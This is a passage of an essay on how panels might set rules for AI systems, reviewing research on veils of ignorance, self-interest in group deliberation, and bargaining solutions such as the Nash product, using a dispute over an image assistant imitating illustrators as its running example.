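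The older participants may have given up more than bias. Some may have believed that hospitals should treat people in the order they arrive, or that discriminating by age is wrong. Neither belief had any bearing on the answer once the exercise turned the question into a gamble over years of life. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that the findings support moral theories that judge actions by their consequences. That puts too much weight on the findings, because asking people only which consequences they would prefer is likely to favour such theories. Asking the panel to compare incomes behind a veil would likewise leave out the illustrator's view that nobody should copy an artist's style without consent.

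### What the choosers still need to know

Rawls's veil hides more than Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everyone wants and how each rule would affect each person, but not which of these people the chooser is. Rawls's choosers don't know any particular facts about their society either. Rawls worried that people's existing wants may come from unjust conditions, so that a rule designed to satisfy those wants would preserve the injustice. A small-scale example is an illustrator who asks for only a dollar a picture after years of falling fees.

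But a panel can't set a rule for an image assistant from general facts about psychology and economics. Suppose one person in 1,000 is an illustrator, and free imitation would save each of the other 999 people $20 a year and cost the illustrator $15,000. Someone with an equal chance of being any of these 1,000 people would gain about $5 on average ((999 × 20 − 15,000) / 1,000 = 4.98). If the illustrator would lose $30,000 instead, that person would lose about $10 on average. The panel needs to know which figure is right, and illustrators are the people most likely to know. A chooser who wanted to protect the worst-off would oppose free imitation in both cases, unless someone who needed cheap pictures was poorer still.

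Facts about particular lives can matter even to people who don't know which life they will have. In many pension systems, poorer people die earlier and so help to pay for the longer retirements of the rich. Krieger and colleagues report in a 2026 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments, that telling people behind a veil about this difference in life expectancy reduced their support for redistribution.

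A thin veil like Harsanyi's would not hide such facts, provided somebody supplied them. It could also include people who are not on the panel, since a member can imagine being an illustrator in Lagos as easily as being the shop owner. But members will imagine being the illustrator only if whoever writes the exercise lists that position.

### Screens at auditions

Institutions already hide information from people who have to make fair decisions. In *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023) describe orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, and credit the screen with increasing the proportion of women hired. US courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury that decides guilt, and many journals hide the names of authors and reviewers from each other.

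Blind auditions work well because a screen keeps the judges from learning who is playing. A veil of ignorance would have to keep judges from knowing facts about themselves. An AI company could copy the audition by having people judge rules for trades other than their own. An illustrator, for example, would decide how far an assistant may imitate a living composer. But the illustrator would quickly notice that the same answer could apply to illustrators.

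Hertwig and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with algorithms. A program that chose patients for extra care had no information about race, but it measured need by past health care spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. Blinding can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates their risk. Similarly, a panel that ignored its members' trades could miss a loss that falls almost entirely on one trade.

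### Whether the illustrator can imagine having no trade

Some philosophers have argued that people can't choose principles without knowing what they most want from life. The illustrator may live for drawing as well as earn an income from it, and someone who ignored that fact might not know how much losing it would matter. Rawls replies that people can know they will need security, rights and an income without knowing their deepest aims. This reply is persuasive for a constitution, but less so for a rule about drawing. He also says that the veil is a thought experiment, which anyone can enter by leaving certain facts out of their reasoning.

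The participants in the harvesting game really didn't know which field they would get, whereas the illustrator knows their own position and can only pretend not to. The ventilator experiments suggest that pretending works only partly. When participants imagined an equal chance of being either patient, 83% of the youngest group wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator, but only 62% of the oldest group did. Both groups had the same instructions and odds, so some of what people knew or felt about their own age must have affected their answers.

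How a company runs the exercise may matter too. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno and colleagues (2023) tested versions based on Rawls and on Harsanyi with self-driving car dilemmas, and found that the effect seemed to depend on the order in which people received information. An image panel that heard about lost commissions before the exercise might choose differently from one that heard about them afterwards. Hearing about the losses first at least gives the shop owner and the teacher a realistic position to imagine.

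The illustrator could do the same exercise and might find that a ban seems less fair from the shop owner's position. But an illustrator who then votes to allow free imitation may lose their livelihood, while an older person loses nothing by giving up the ventilator in an online study.

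## Whether discussion itself moves people away from self-interest

Unlike people behind a veil of ignorance, people in an ordinary discussion know what they have at stake. Defenders of the classic ideal of deliberation hoped that arguing for the common good would gradually make people care about the common good. Several groups of researchers have tested this by asking people what they want before and after a discussion. How much discussion can reduce self-interest depends on how selfish people's opinions were to begin with, which political scientists still dispute.

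### What people want before they talk

In *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991), David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed surveys that compared people's views on a policy with what they stood to gain from it. The connection was usually weak. The exceptions were mostly policies with large and obvious personal effects, such as tax cuts for homeowners. In 2008, *The American Voter Revisited*, a study of US elections, reported a scholarly consensus that self-interest was "not a major determinant" of people's opinions or votes.

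Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, reject that consensus. In ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*, they give the example of a large American survey in which over half of unemployed people wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with about a quarter of full-time workers. They also think other researchers define self-interest too narrowly. By the usual definition, an unemployed person who supports unemployment benefits is self-interested, but a member of a religious minority who opposes discrimination against that minority is acting for a group. Weeden and Kurzban see no good reason to treat the two differently, since both would benefit along with others like them.

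The economist Bryan Caplan is unconvinced, and in *Rejoinder to Weeden* he wants to see whether the effects of self-interest remain once researchers control for other differences between people, such as ideology. If the gap between the unemployed and full-time workers were 25 percentage points overall, but only 10 among people who share an ideology, then on Caplan's approach self-interest would explain at most 10 points. But if some people moved to the left because they lost their jobs, part of the other 15 points would also be an effect of self-interest, and controlling for ideology would leave it out.

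The dispute matters less for someone with as much at stake as the illustrator, because even Sears and Funk expected self-interest to show when the stakes were large and clear. Kurzban concedes in *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think* (Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine) that self-interest may not matter on questions far from everyday concerns, and for most people, how formal a chatbot sounds is probably one of them. An experiment on whether discussion reduces self-interest therefore needs participants with a clear stake in the outcome.

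### Ten minutes of chat in Lyon

Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026), in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, gave people such a stake. They brought 240 participants, most of them students, to a laboratory in Lyon and put them in groups of five. A random draw gave each person a position from A to E, which they kept throughout. Everyone then ranked seven ways of dividing money among their group. The table shows the two extremes and the middle option.

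| Position | Most unequal | Middle | Most equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ("rich") | €26.50 | €19.00 | €11.00 |
| B ("rich") | €16.00 | €13.50 | €11.00 |
| C ("median") | €11.00 | €11.00 | €11.00 |
| D ("poor") | €5.00 | €8.00 | €11.00 |
| E ("poor") | €1.50 | €6.00 | €11.00 |
| Total | €60.00 | €57.50 | €55.00 |

Equality costs A and B money and benefits D and E. C gets €11 whatever happens, so C's ranking shows what someone prefers with no money at stake. Equality also shrinks the total by up to €5, so the rich can defend the option that pays them more without appealing to self-interest. The participants never saw the labels "rich", "median" and "poor".

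Of the 240 people, 175 ranked the options, discussed them with their group for ten minutes in a written chat, and ranked them again. They then moved to new groups and ranked the options a third time, without discussion. All the rankings were private. If the computer picked someone's ranking to decide the payment, the options they had ranked higher were more likely to be paid out, so nobody could gain by misstating what they wanted.

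Before the chat, 46% of these participants put the most equal division first. That share rose to 65% after the chat, then fell to 55% in the new groups. Support for the most unequal division fell from 40% to 20%, then rose to 32%.

Ferreira and colleagues also scored each person's whole ranking of the seven options from 0 to 1. The score is the share of the 21 possible pairs in which the person placed the more equal option higher, so someone who always preferred the more unequal option scores 0.

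| Position | Before the chat | After the chat | In a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich (70 people) | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Median (35 people) | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Poor (70 people) | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Everyone | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The poor wanted equality from the start and had little room to change. The rich changed the most, but mostly changed back as soon as they joined new groups. Before the chat, 76% of them had ranked the options strictly from most unequal to most equal. The share fell to 40% after the chat and rose to 70% in the new groups.

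The median members' scores give a rough standard for judging how self-interested the rich were. The rich scored 0.61 below them before the chat, 0.48 below after it, and 0.69 below in the new groups. The discussion had a lasting effect on the preferences of people without a stake, but the rich ended up further from the standard than they started.

Being generous also cost participants little. The computer paid out for only one of three rounds, chose between the private rankings and a group vote, and then picked one of five members, so any one private ranking had a 1 in 30 chance of counting. Even for A, who had €15.50 to lose, ranking the equal division first cost about 50 cents at most on average. The odds were the same before and after the chat, so they can't explain why the rich changed. But people may find it harder to be generous when a rule is certain to take effect.

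### Why the rich changed back

Ferreira and colleagues consider three ways a discussion might change what people want. People may hear arguments that persuade them. They may learn what others have chosen and want to compare well with them, which psychologists call social comparison. Or they may come to feel attached to the group, which Ferreira and colleagues call social identity.

The third round helps to separate persuasion from attachment to the group. If an argument had convinced A that equal shares were fair, it would apply equally to the next group, since the positions and sums were the same. An attachment to the first group would give A no reason to be generous to strangers. Ferreira and colleagues therefore attribute any change that disappeared between the second and third rounds to group identity.

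Ferreira and colleagues estimated the effect of social comparison using the other 65 participants, who had no chat. These participants learned how many members of their group had put each option first, then spent ten minutes writing about the reasons for and against the options. They could compare themselves with others, but nobody argued with them and they couldn't bond through conversation. Their average score rose only from 0.52 to 0.57. The researchers attribute that rise to comparison, and any lasting change in the chat groups beyond that amount to persuasion.

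On these estimates, identity accounts for 0.228 of the 0.312 rise among the rich, or nearly three-quarters. Among median members, it accounts for only 0.020 of the 0.214 rise, and persuasion and comparison together account for the rest. These figures come from a regression, so they differ slightly from the simple averages. The experiment was too small to separate persuasion from comparison reliably.

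The arguments in the messages seem to have had some effect. The average group made 5.5 arguments about equality or fairness and 0.5 about the larger total. Groups that heard more arguments about equality or fairness moved further towards equality, up to a point, and groups that heard more about the total moved less. The rich rarely appealed to the total to make their own advantage sound public-spirited, although Elster would have predicted that they would. They may have found it awkward to defend €26.50 for one person and €1.50 for another when a random draw had decided who got which.

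"Identity" may be too specific a name for what disappeared in the third round. Ferreira and colleagues use it broadly for any psychological bond that forms through communication, including a sense of having made a kind of contract. A rich member who had typed "let's all take 11" might have kept to it out of honesty, without feeling any attachment to the group. Ferreira and colleagues also acknowledge that people who join a new group might need to be persuaded again that fairness matters, in which case their method would overstate the effect of identity and understate that of persuasion.

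The result for people without a stake is also less certain than it looks. The median members who only wrote essays went from 0.56 to 0.71, a rise of 0.15, compared with 0.18 for those who chatted. Only 13 median members were in the essay group, so the comparison is weak, but someone like the retired teacher might learn almost as much from seeing how others had voted and thinking about it for ten minutes as from chatting.

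Luck decided which students were rich in the Lyon experiment, so none of them could claim to have earned their position. The illustrator, however, has spent years learning to draw and could say that the income from it is deserved. The shop owner might well accept that, or might answer that running a shop is hard work too. Each group in Lyon also had two rich and two poor members, and an AI company could easily fail to balance its groups this way.

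### A few dollars a month for wind power

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Texas. In the late 1990s, the state's electricity companies had to consult their customers about future sources of power, and eight of them held Deliberative Polls. In this method, researchers survey a random sample of the public, invite them to spend a weekend discussing the subject in small groups and questioning experts, and then repeat the survey.

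Wang, Fishkin and Luskin (2020), in *Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?*, analysed seven of the eight polls. They define public spirit as support for policies that benefit the community, even if the supporter might end up worse off. They measured it with confidential questionnaires that asked people whether they would pay more for renewable energy, for conservation, and to make sure that everyone's basic needs were met. Willingness to pay rose for all three. Wang's earlier thesis on the same polls, *Considered opinions and better citizens* (2016), also examined whether people changed for reasons that concerned the community and not just their own finances, since people can support a public good for selfish reasons.

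Many more people became willing to pay extra, but the amounts were small. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) reports that the share willing to pay something extra for purposes such as wind or solar power rose from 52% to 84% across the eight polls. The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013) puts the extra payment at $2 to $5 a month. In Houston, the share who wanted their electricity company to use more renewable energy rose from 51% to 76%, according to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998).

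People may have changed their answers because they learned something about prices. Suppose a customer would always have paid $3 a month for wind power but believed that less than $20 would make no difference. The customer says no before the weekend. After learning that $3 is enough, the customer says yes, without caring any more about the community than before. Luskin and colleagues themselves suspect that many participants learned how much a small increase could achieve.

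Support for a charge on every household can also be entirely selfish, while an offer to pay alone is harder to explain by self-interest. If cleaner air is worth $5 a month to someone, and the air improves only if everyone pays, a charge of $3 on every household leaves that person $2 better off. The same person would lose nearly $3 by paying alone, because one household's money makes almost no difference to the air.

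The answers about poorer customers are better evidence of public spirit. In the three polls that Luskin and colleagues examined most closely, participants came to think it more important to price electricity so that people on low incomes could meet their basic needs. Someone who can already pay the bill gains nothing from such pricing. But participants were slightly poorer on average than people who declined to come, so some may have expected to benefit.

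None of the Texas polls had a control group, and just under 10% of the people selected took part, even though the organisers paid them $100 to $150 for attending. A single persuasive speaker could also have swayed a poll. At the Corpus Christi poll, according to the Texas Tribune, Karl Rábago flew a kite during the lunch hour to hint at how windy the place was. But the eight polls used 231 different experts, most of whom appeared only once, and opinions changed in broadly similar ways each time, so one speaker is unlikely to have produced all the changes.

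A poll in New Haven, Connecticut, involved a sharper conflict of interests. It asked residents of the city and the surrounding towns about sharing tax revenue, which could cost some towns money. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment inside this poll, designed to separate the effect of discussing an issue from the effects of the rest of the event. Involve's research summary, *The impact of deliberation on empathy and common interest*, reports that support for sharing revenue on developments that would help the region rose significantly. It also describes polls in China where participants chose building projects that would serve the wider community.

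The Texas participants answered their final questionnaire at the end of the weekend, so it is comparable to the second round in Lyon. If Ferreira and colleagues had stopped after that round, they would have reported that discussion made the rich much less selfish.

### Saying where you stand first

How a discussion begins can also affect what people say at the end. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) had 122 students in Geneva discuss whether foreigners who had lived there for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. They randomly divided the students into twelve groups and used three formats. In the first, members began by stating and defending a position. In the second, they only introduced themselves at the start. In the third, they discussed relevant values, principles and facts for about 40 minutes before taking a position.

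| Format | Average opinion change (scale of 0 to 10) | Significant gain in knowledge | Remarks with a relevant consideration | Empty remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position first | 1.0 | Yes | 91% | 7% |
| No position | 1.8 | No | 81% | 16% |
| Reflection first | 1.2 | Yes | 81% | 15% |

The students who changed their minds most had learned the least, and they also followed their groups. In the format with no opening positions, a student's change of opinion depended heavily on the other members' initial opinions. The estimates imply that a student would become about 3 points less favourable to foreigners' rights if the typical other member started at 5, and about 1.4 points more favourable if that member started at 9. Baccaro and colleagues found no significant influence of this kind in the other two formats. Each format had only four groups, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the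 results are a good reason not to treat a large change of opinion as a sign of a good discussion.

Opinion did not always become more generous, either. Students who took no opening position became 1.4 points less favourable to foreigners' rights on average, and they had also heard the fewest arguments for extending those rights. The average in the other formats hardly changed.

The experiment varied when people stated their positions, such as "I'm against this", but did not ask anyone to state an interest, such as "I have lived here for nine years and can't vote". A welcome address also asked all the students to think about principles and the general interest, so no group followed the revised ideal. About 44% of the students were foreign citizens, and some of them stood to gain from the proposal, but citizenship made no significant difference to how much students' opinions changed.

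The results still bear on Fung's worry that people who argue for their own advantage will become less willing to change their minds. Stating a position publicly seems to make it harder to give up, perhaps because people fear losing face. An illustrator who opens with "I need three dollars a picture" has taken a position, whereas describing a bad year for commissions would disclose an interest without committing to a figure. The Geneva study did not test whether opening with an interest instead of a position leaves people freer to change their minds.

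### Whether the advantaged lead the rest

If discussion made people less selfish only by moving them towards the views of higher-status participants, it would replace one group's self-interest with another's. Sanders and Young feared something like this. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for it in 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. For each of the 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue it discussed, they checked whether the group's average opinion had moved towards the view its men, better-educated members or richer members had held at the start.

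Groups moved towards the views of their advantaged members in between 44.7% and 48.5% of cases, depending on the kind of advantage. If advantaged members regularly prevailed, the figure would be well above half. The average movement was tiny, at most 0.015 on a 0 to 1 scale. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged usually moved slightly further.

This is reassuring about Deliberative Polls, but it may be due largely to their design. Organisers assign people to groups at random and give them balanced information. Moderators don't ask for a joint decision and discourage shows of hands, and participants record their final opinions privately. Luskin and colleagues warn that groups with other designs, especially those that have to reach agreement, sometimes show strong domination. The image panel has to settle on a rule, so it lacks one of these protections.

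Counting all issues equally can also hide what happened on the ones people care about most. Suppose a panel discusses ten questions about an assistant. The shop owners get their way on the two that affect what they pay, and the group moves away from them on the other eight, which are about tone. The method would record movement towards the shop owners in only 20% of cases, even though they got everything that mattered to them. To rule this out, researchers would have to record what each participant stood to gain on each question. Sex, education and income are poor substitutes for that information.

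### What an answer after discussion measures

Suppose the shop owner opposes a fee for artists, discusses it with the illustrator for an afternoon, and then votes for it. The shop owner may have reached a judgment that will last, may feel loyal to someone they have just met, or may have gone along with the group. A developer who sees only the vote can't tell which of these happened.

Conformity is the easiest of these to guard against. Private answers help, and Ferreira and colleagues found no sign of it in Lyon, where groups moved towards equality whatever their typical member had wanted at first. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for it on a larger scale in two online polls run with Meta, one of them about generative AI policy. They reasoned that if people only drift towards the average, those most in favour of a proposal before the discussion will still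 be most in favour afterwards. So they ranked participants from least to most favourable and measured how much the order changed. On 97% of questions in one poll and 93% in the other, it changed more among people who took part in the discussions than among people who only answered the surveys.

Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people may have reconsidered, but conformity could also produce it, because they ranked participants across the whole poll and people can only conform to the small group they are in. Suppose the two members of one group start at 2 and 7, and the two members of another start at 6 and 9. If everyone moves halfway to their own group's average, the person at 7 drops to 5.75 and the person at 6 rises to 6.75, so they change places through conformity alone.

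A third poll gives better evidence that reasons matter. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from its discussions, and found that groups moved towards the side that members had spoken up for. The link was stronger when speakers had justified what they said, but not when they had said something new. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, so the justifications may not have caused the change.

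Loyalty to the group is harder to deal with, because it looks like a change in people's views, and in some ways is one. A company that trains an assistant on what people say straight after a discussion is using answers like those from the second round in Lyon. But the assistant's rules will apply to millions of people the participants have never met, which is closer to the third round, when the rich had gone back most of the way to where they started.

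The second-round answers still have some value. The illustrator is one of the people the rule affects, and a shop owner who has heard about lost commissions may understand the question better than one who hasn't. Loyalty among the participants is fine when the terms bind only them, but it becomes a problem when they set a rule for others. A panel whose members have grown fond of one another may be generous to its own illustrator and overlook the one in Lagos.

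The retired teacher's answer after a discussion is probably the safest to use, because the median members in Lyon gave nearly the same answers to a new group. For the shop owner, the company could add a third round a few weeks later, asking privately whether an assistant that makes background music for shops should pay the composers it imitates. The shop owner would again save money if the answer were no, but would never have met the composers. If the shop owner would pay illustrators but not composers, and can't give a reason for the difference, the illustrator's presence in the room probably had a large influence on the vote for the artists' fee.

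## Negotiating over an AI's values once interests are stated

Unlike the classic ideal of deliberation, the revised ideal allows deliberative negotiation, in which people with conflicting interests justify their claims to one another and don't make threats. A shop owner who votes for an artists' fee out of loyalty to an illustrator may regret it a week later. If the two had negotiated, the shop owner would have got something in return and would have a selfish reason to keep to the fee.

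### Four kinds of agreement

*Deliberative and Non-Deliberative Negotiations* (Mansbridge, 2009) describes four kinds of agreement that people can reach, at least in principle, without coercive power. Coercive power means getting others to act against their interests by force or the threat of a sanction. Lying counts as coercive power because someone who believes a lie may give up something they would otherwise have kept.

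The simplest kind is convergence, where people who start with different opinions come to support the same rule for the same reasons. The illustrator and the shop owner might disagree at first about whether the assistant may add a living artist's signature to a picture, then both conclude that this would deceive customers.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people support the same rule for different reasons. The illustrator may want the assistant to refuse to copy a finished picture because the illustrator considers copying theft, while the shop owner may want it to refuse because the artist could sue. They don't need to settle whose reason is better until the two reasons lead to different answers, as they might for a picture whose copyright has expired.

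Integrative negotiation looks for an option that gives both sides what they want. The American management theorist Mary Parker Follett gave the standard example in *Constructive Conflict* (1925). Another reader in a small room at the Harvard library wanted the window open, and Follett wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. That suited them both because Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off her, and the other reader only wanted more air. In a compromise, each would have given up part of what they wanted, and Follett thought that people who do this usually try to get the rest later.

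Her first rule for finding such solutions was to "put your cards on the table". In a wage dispute in Massachusetts, the lowest-paid workers earned $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody expected the employers to pay that much, so the employers could not tell from the demand what the workers thought they should have.

The image panel could reach a solution like Follett's if the illustrator earned a living from children's books and the shop owner only wanted pictures for signs. The assistant could then imitate living artists for signs but refuse to do so for books. This would not work if the illustrator also relied on income from signs, because integration depends on people wanting different things. Follett's solution of opening a window in the next room also depended on that room being empty. A rule that affects millions of people can rarely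 avoid burdening someone outside the negotiation, and this one would take work from sign painters.

Once the parties have found every gain they can share, more for one means less for the other. In a fully cooperative distributive negotiation, they tell each other what they need and look for a division that both consider fair, rather than each trying to get as much as possible. The couple with two job offers did this when they chose Boston and gave first say in the next decision to the partner who lost out.

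Mansbridge accepts that democracies also need negotiations in which people put pressure on one another. She would judge those negotiations by different standards, including how equal the parties' power is.

### Walking out and waiting

Suppose the shop owner says "two dollars a picture or I'm leaving". This is a threat if the shop owner uses it to make the illustrator accept poor terms for fear of getting nothing, even though everyone is free to leave a negotiation. "Above two dollars I'd buy stock photos instead" is different, because it gives the illustrator information that any workable fee has to take into account. That statement would be a lie if the shop owner were actually willing to pay three dollars.

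Even an honest statement of this kind puts pressure on the other side. The amount of pressure depends on what each party gets if the negotiation fails, which is called the disagreement point. Suppose a picture in the illustrator's style is worth $4 to the shop owner, who can't get one anywhere else. A fee of $2 leaves each of them $2 better off. Then a rival company releases a free assistant that imitates the illustrator less well, and its pictures are worth $3 to the shop owner. The illustrator's picture is now worth only $1 more than the free one, so if they split the difference equally, the illustrator gets 50 cents. The fee falls even though the shop owner has not lied or threatened anyone. A generous shop owner could pay the full $1, but above that would be better off with the free picture.

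People who like things as they are have the strongest position. If the assistant already imitates living artists and will continue until the panel agrees on something else, the shop owner can keep getting free pictures by rejecting every proposal, so the burden of persuasion falls on the illustrator. Requiring unanimity, which is meant to protect minorities, would make this worse. The company can also favour one side without attending the negotiation, because it decides what the assistant does in the meantime.

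### The product of the gains

The American mathematician John Nash put the disagreement point at the centre of his theory of bargaining. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), made a few general assumptions about how people behave and derived a single solution from them. If an option gives two parties u₁ and u₂, and they would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, the solution is the option with the largest value of

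(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among those that leave neither party worse off than the disagreement point. Anyone using the formula has to remove the other options first, because two losses also multiply to a positive number.

Suppose the illustrator and the shop owner each score four rules from 0 to 10 by how well each rule would serve them. If they can't agree, the assistant will keep unpredictably imitating some artists and refusing to imitate others. The illustrator scores this outcome at 3 and the shop owner at 4.

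| Rule | Illustrator's score (gain) | Shop owner's score (gain) | Product of gains | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free imitation | 1 (−2) | 9 (+5) | Illustrator would refuse | 10 |
| Refusal | 9 (+6) | 1 (−3) | Shop owner would refuse | 10 |
| Licensed imitation with a fee | 6 (+3) | 7 (+3) | 9 | 13 |
| Non-commercial imitation only | 7 (+4) | 5 (+1) | 4 | 12 |

The licence wins, with a product of 9 against 4. Multiplying the gains favours options that spread them more evenly, since a total gain of 6 has a product of 9 if the two parties get 3 each and 5 if one gets 5 and the other gets 1.

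Nash showed that only this formula meets four requirements. The parties should never settle for an option if another would be better for both. If their situations are identical, they should get the same. Changing the units in which they score the options should not change which one they choose, and neither should removing an option they weren't going to choose.

The product meets the requirement about units, but the sum doesn't. If the shop owner had used a scale from 0 to 30, the sum would instead favour free imitation, by 28 to 27, while the product would still favour the licence, by 27 to 12. The panel therefore doesn't have to decide whether a point means as much to the illustrator as to the shop owner. But for the same reason, the formula can't take account of who has more at stake. It would give the same answer if each of the illustrator's points stood for $5,000 a year and each of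 the shop owner's for $50.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) also derives a unique solution, but from a different set of four reasonable requirements. It gives each party the same fraction of the most they could have gained. The licence comes closest to this too, because it gives the illustrator three-quarters of their largest possible gain and the shop owner all of theirs. The non-commercial rule gives the illustrator all of their largest possible gain and the shop owner only a third of theirs.

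The disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the panel fails to agree, matters more than the choice between these formulas. If the assistant will imitate everyone for free until the panel agrees, the disagreement point is (1, 9). Every other rule would leave the shop owner worse off, so the shop owner would block any change. If the default is refusal, the illustrator can block every change in the same way. The sum favours the licence in all three cases because it ignores the default. A company that promised to adopt the Nash solution could still decide the result in advance by choosing the default.

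### Fifty-one dollars for everyone

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine tested whether people prefer the product or the sum. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted their views on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three groups of equal size by different amounts, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit or the wait for an appointment. Participants chose the "best compromise".

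In one scenario, the first of three proposals would save the three groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit. The second would save them $1, $101 and $101, and the third would save each group $51. The second has the largest total savings, $203 against $153 for the third, but the third has the largest product of the three groups' savings, 132,651 against 10,201 for the second.

Some participants saw charts as well as numbers. In the area chart, the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area. In the volume chart, the proposal with the largest product was the biggest box. The table gives the results for scenarios in which one proposal had the largest product and another had the largest sum, with 216 answers in each row.

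| Charts | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

The product did best among people who saw the area chart, even though that chart should have helped the sum. Without charts, many participants seem to have struggled with the numbers. When one proposal had both the highest product and the highest sum, only 42% of participants without charts chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. In other comparisons, participants also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality and to the proposal with the highest minimum.

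The word "compromise" may have made participants more likely to favour the Nash product, since it suggests that every group should get something. The participants also belonged to none of the groups, so they were closer to judges than to negotiators. For the image panel, the main limitation is that the researchers gave every group the same disagreement point. The study therefore shows that people dislike leaving a group with almost nothing, but not that they would accept the Nash solution when the default already favours one side. Someone who chose $51 for every group might well prefer the licence to free imitation, even if free imitation was the default.

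The choice of formula won't matter on many questions. The product and the sum led to different outcomes in about 17% of scenarios where benefits were random values between 1 and 101, and in under 1% of scenarios where benefits could only be 1, 51 or 101.

### Contracts for AI systems

The social contract tradition holds that an arrangement can be legitimate or just because everyone subject to it agrees, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* notes that this idea is less simple than it seems. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply the tradition to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They object to training a system on everyone's combined preferences, partly because this requires a common scale for comparing one person's gains with another's. They also doubt that any developer would build a system that served all of humanity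 impartially, given what developers have to do to raise money.

They would instead have the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system based on its role, so a self-driving car would follow different standards from an assistant. Self-interested people could accept such standards because each would benefit, and they would have less to agree on because they could settle general requirements without ranking every possible outcome or sharing a moral theory.

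One of their examples resembles the image panel. If a developer asked users whether they would enjoy a model that could produce copyrighted short stories, most might say yes, so counting their answers would favour copying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, define a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties freely join because each expects to do better than with their best outside option. It must be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. They take the Nash product as one way to measure how good an agreement is. But negotiating takes time and money, so they propose that an AI system choose whichever method of finding an agreement has the highest value of

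expected product of gains − cost of the method

Having people negotiate takes the most resources. Virtual bargaining, in which the system simulates what the people affected would say and agree to, takes fewer. The system could also work out what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way, or follow a rule that people have already settled. If a town bans noise after 10 p.m., following the rule is usually enough. But if every neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, a system that treated the rule as a stand-in for the neighbours' agreement would allow it.

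Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file without permission. In half of the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to apply rules often got these cases wrong. Models that simulated a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the most text. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and length.

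The high scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers by mutual benefit, the same standard the negotiation prompt told the models to use. The experiment shows that models can follow the method, but nobody asked real colleagues whether they would mind. The hard cases also didn't test a conflict like the one between the illustrator and the shop owner, who want different rules, because the colleague would be glad that someone had opened the file.

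### When the parties can't agree

In case people won't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, among other answers, that a system could follow norms people would hypothetically agree to. This helps with details that a contract leaves out, but it doesn't remove the problem of the default. If free imitation is what happens without a deal, the simulated shop owner can refuse every change the simulated illustrator wants.

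People who disagree could also use separate systems, each following its own user's standards. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes recent work in which different stakeholders likewise set their own targets. This works well when the choice has little effect on others, as with how formal an assistant sounds. But an illustrator gains nothing from an assistant that refuses to imitate artists if the shop owner's assistant will do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms other people. They hope the parties would then at least agree on minimal safety standards, but these would probably not cover an illustrator's lost commissions.

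The illustrator might get more from another possibility they mention, an agreement to compensate someone for a harm when no option benefits everybody. If free imitation is the default, the shop owner could pay the illustrator even though the shop gains nothing from the payment. But this requires the shop owner to care about fairness, so self-interest is no longer enough to sustain the agreement.

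### A fair place to start

An agreement means little if one side had to accept whatever it could get. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier imagines masters who offer to stop beating their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them willingly. Both sides would gain, because the slaves would avoid pain and the masters would save effort. But the slaves gain only compared with being beaten, and once the beatings stop, they have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier therefore excludes from the starting point for bargaining any advantage that one party gained by making the other worse off.

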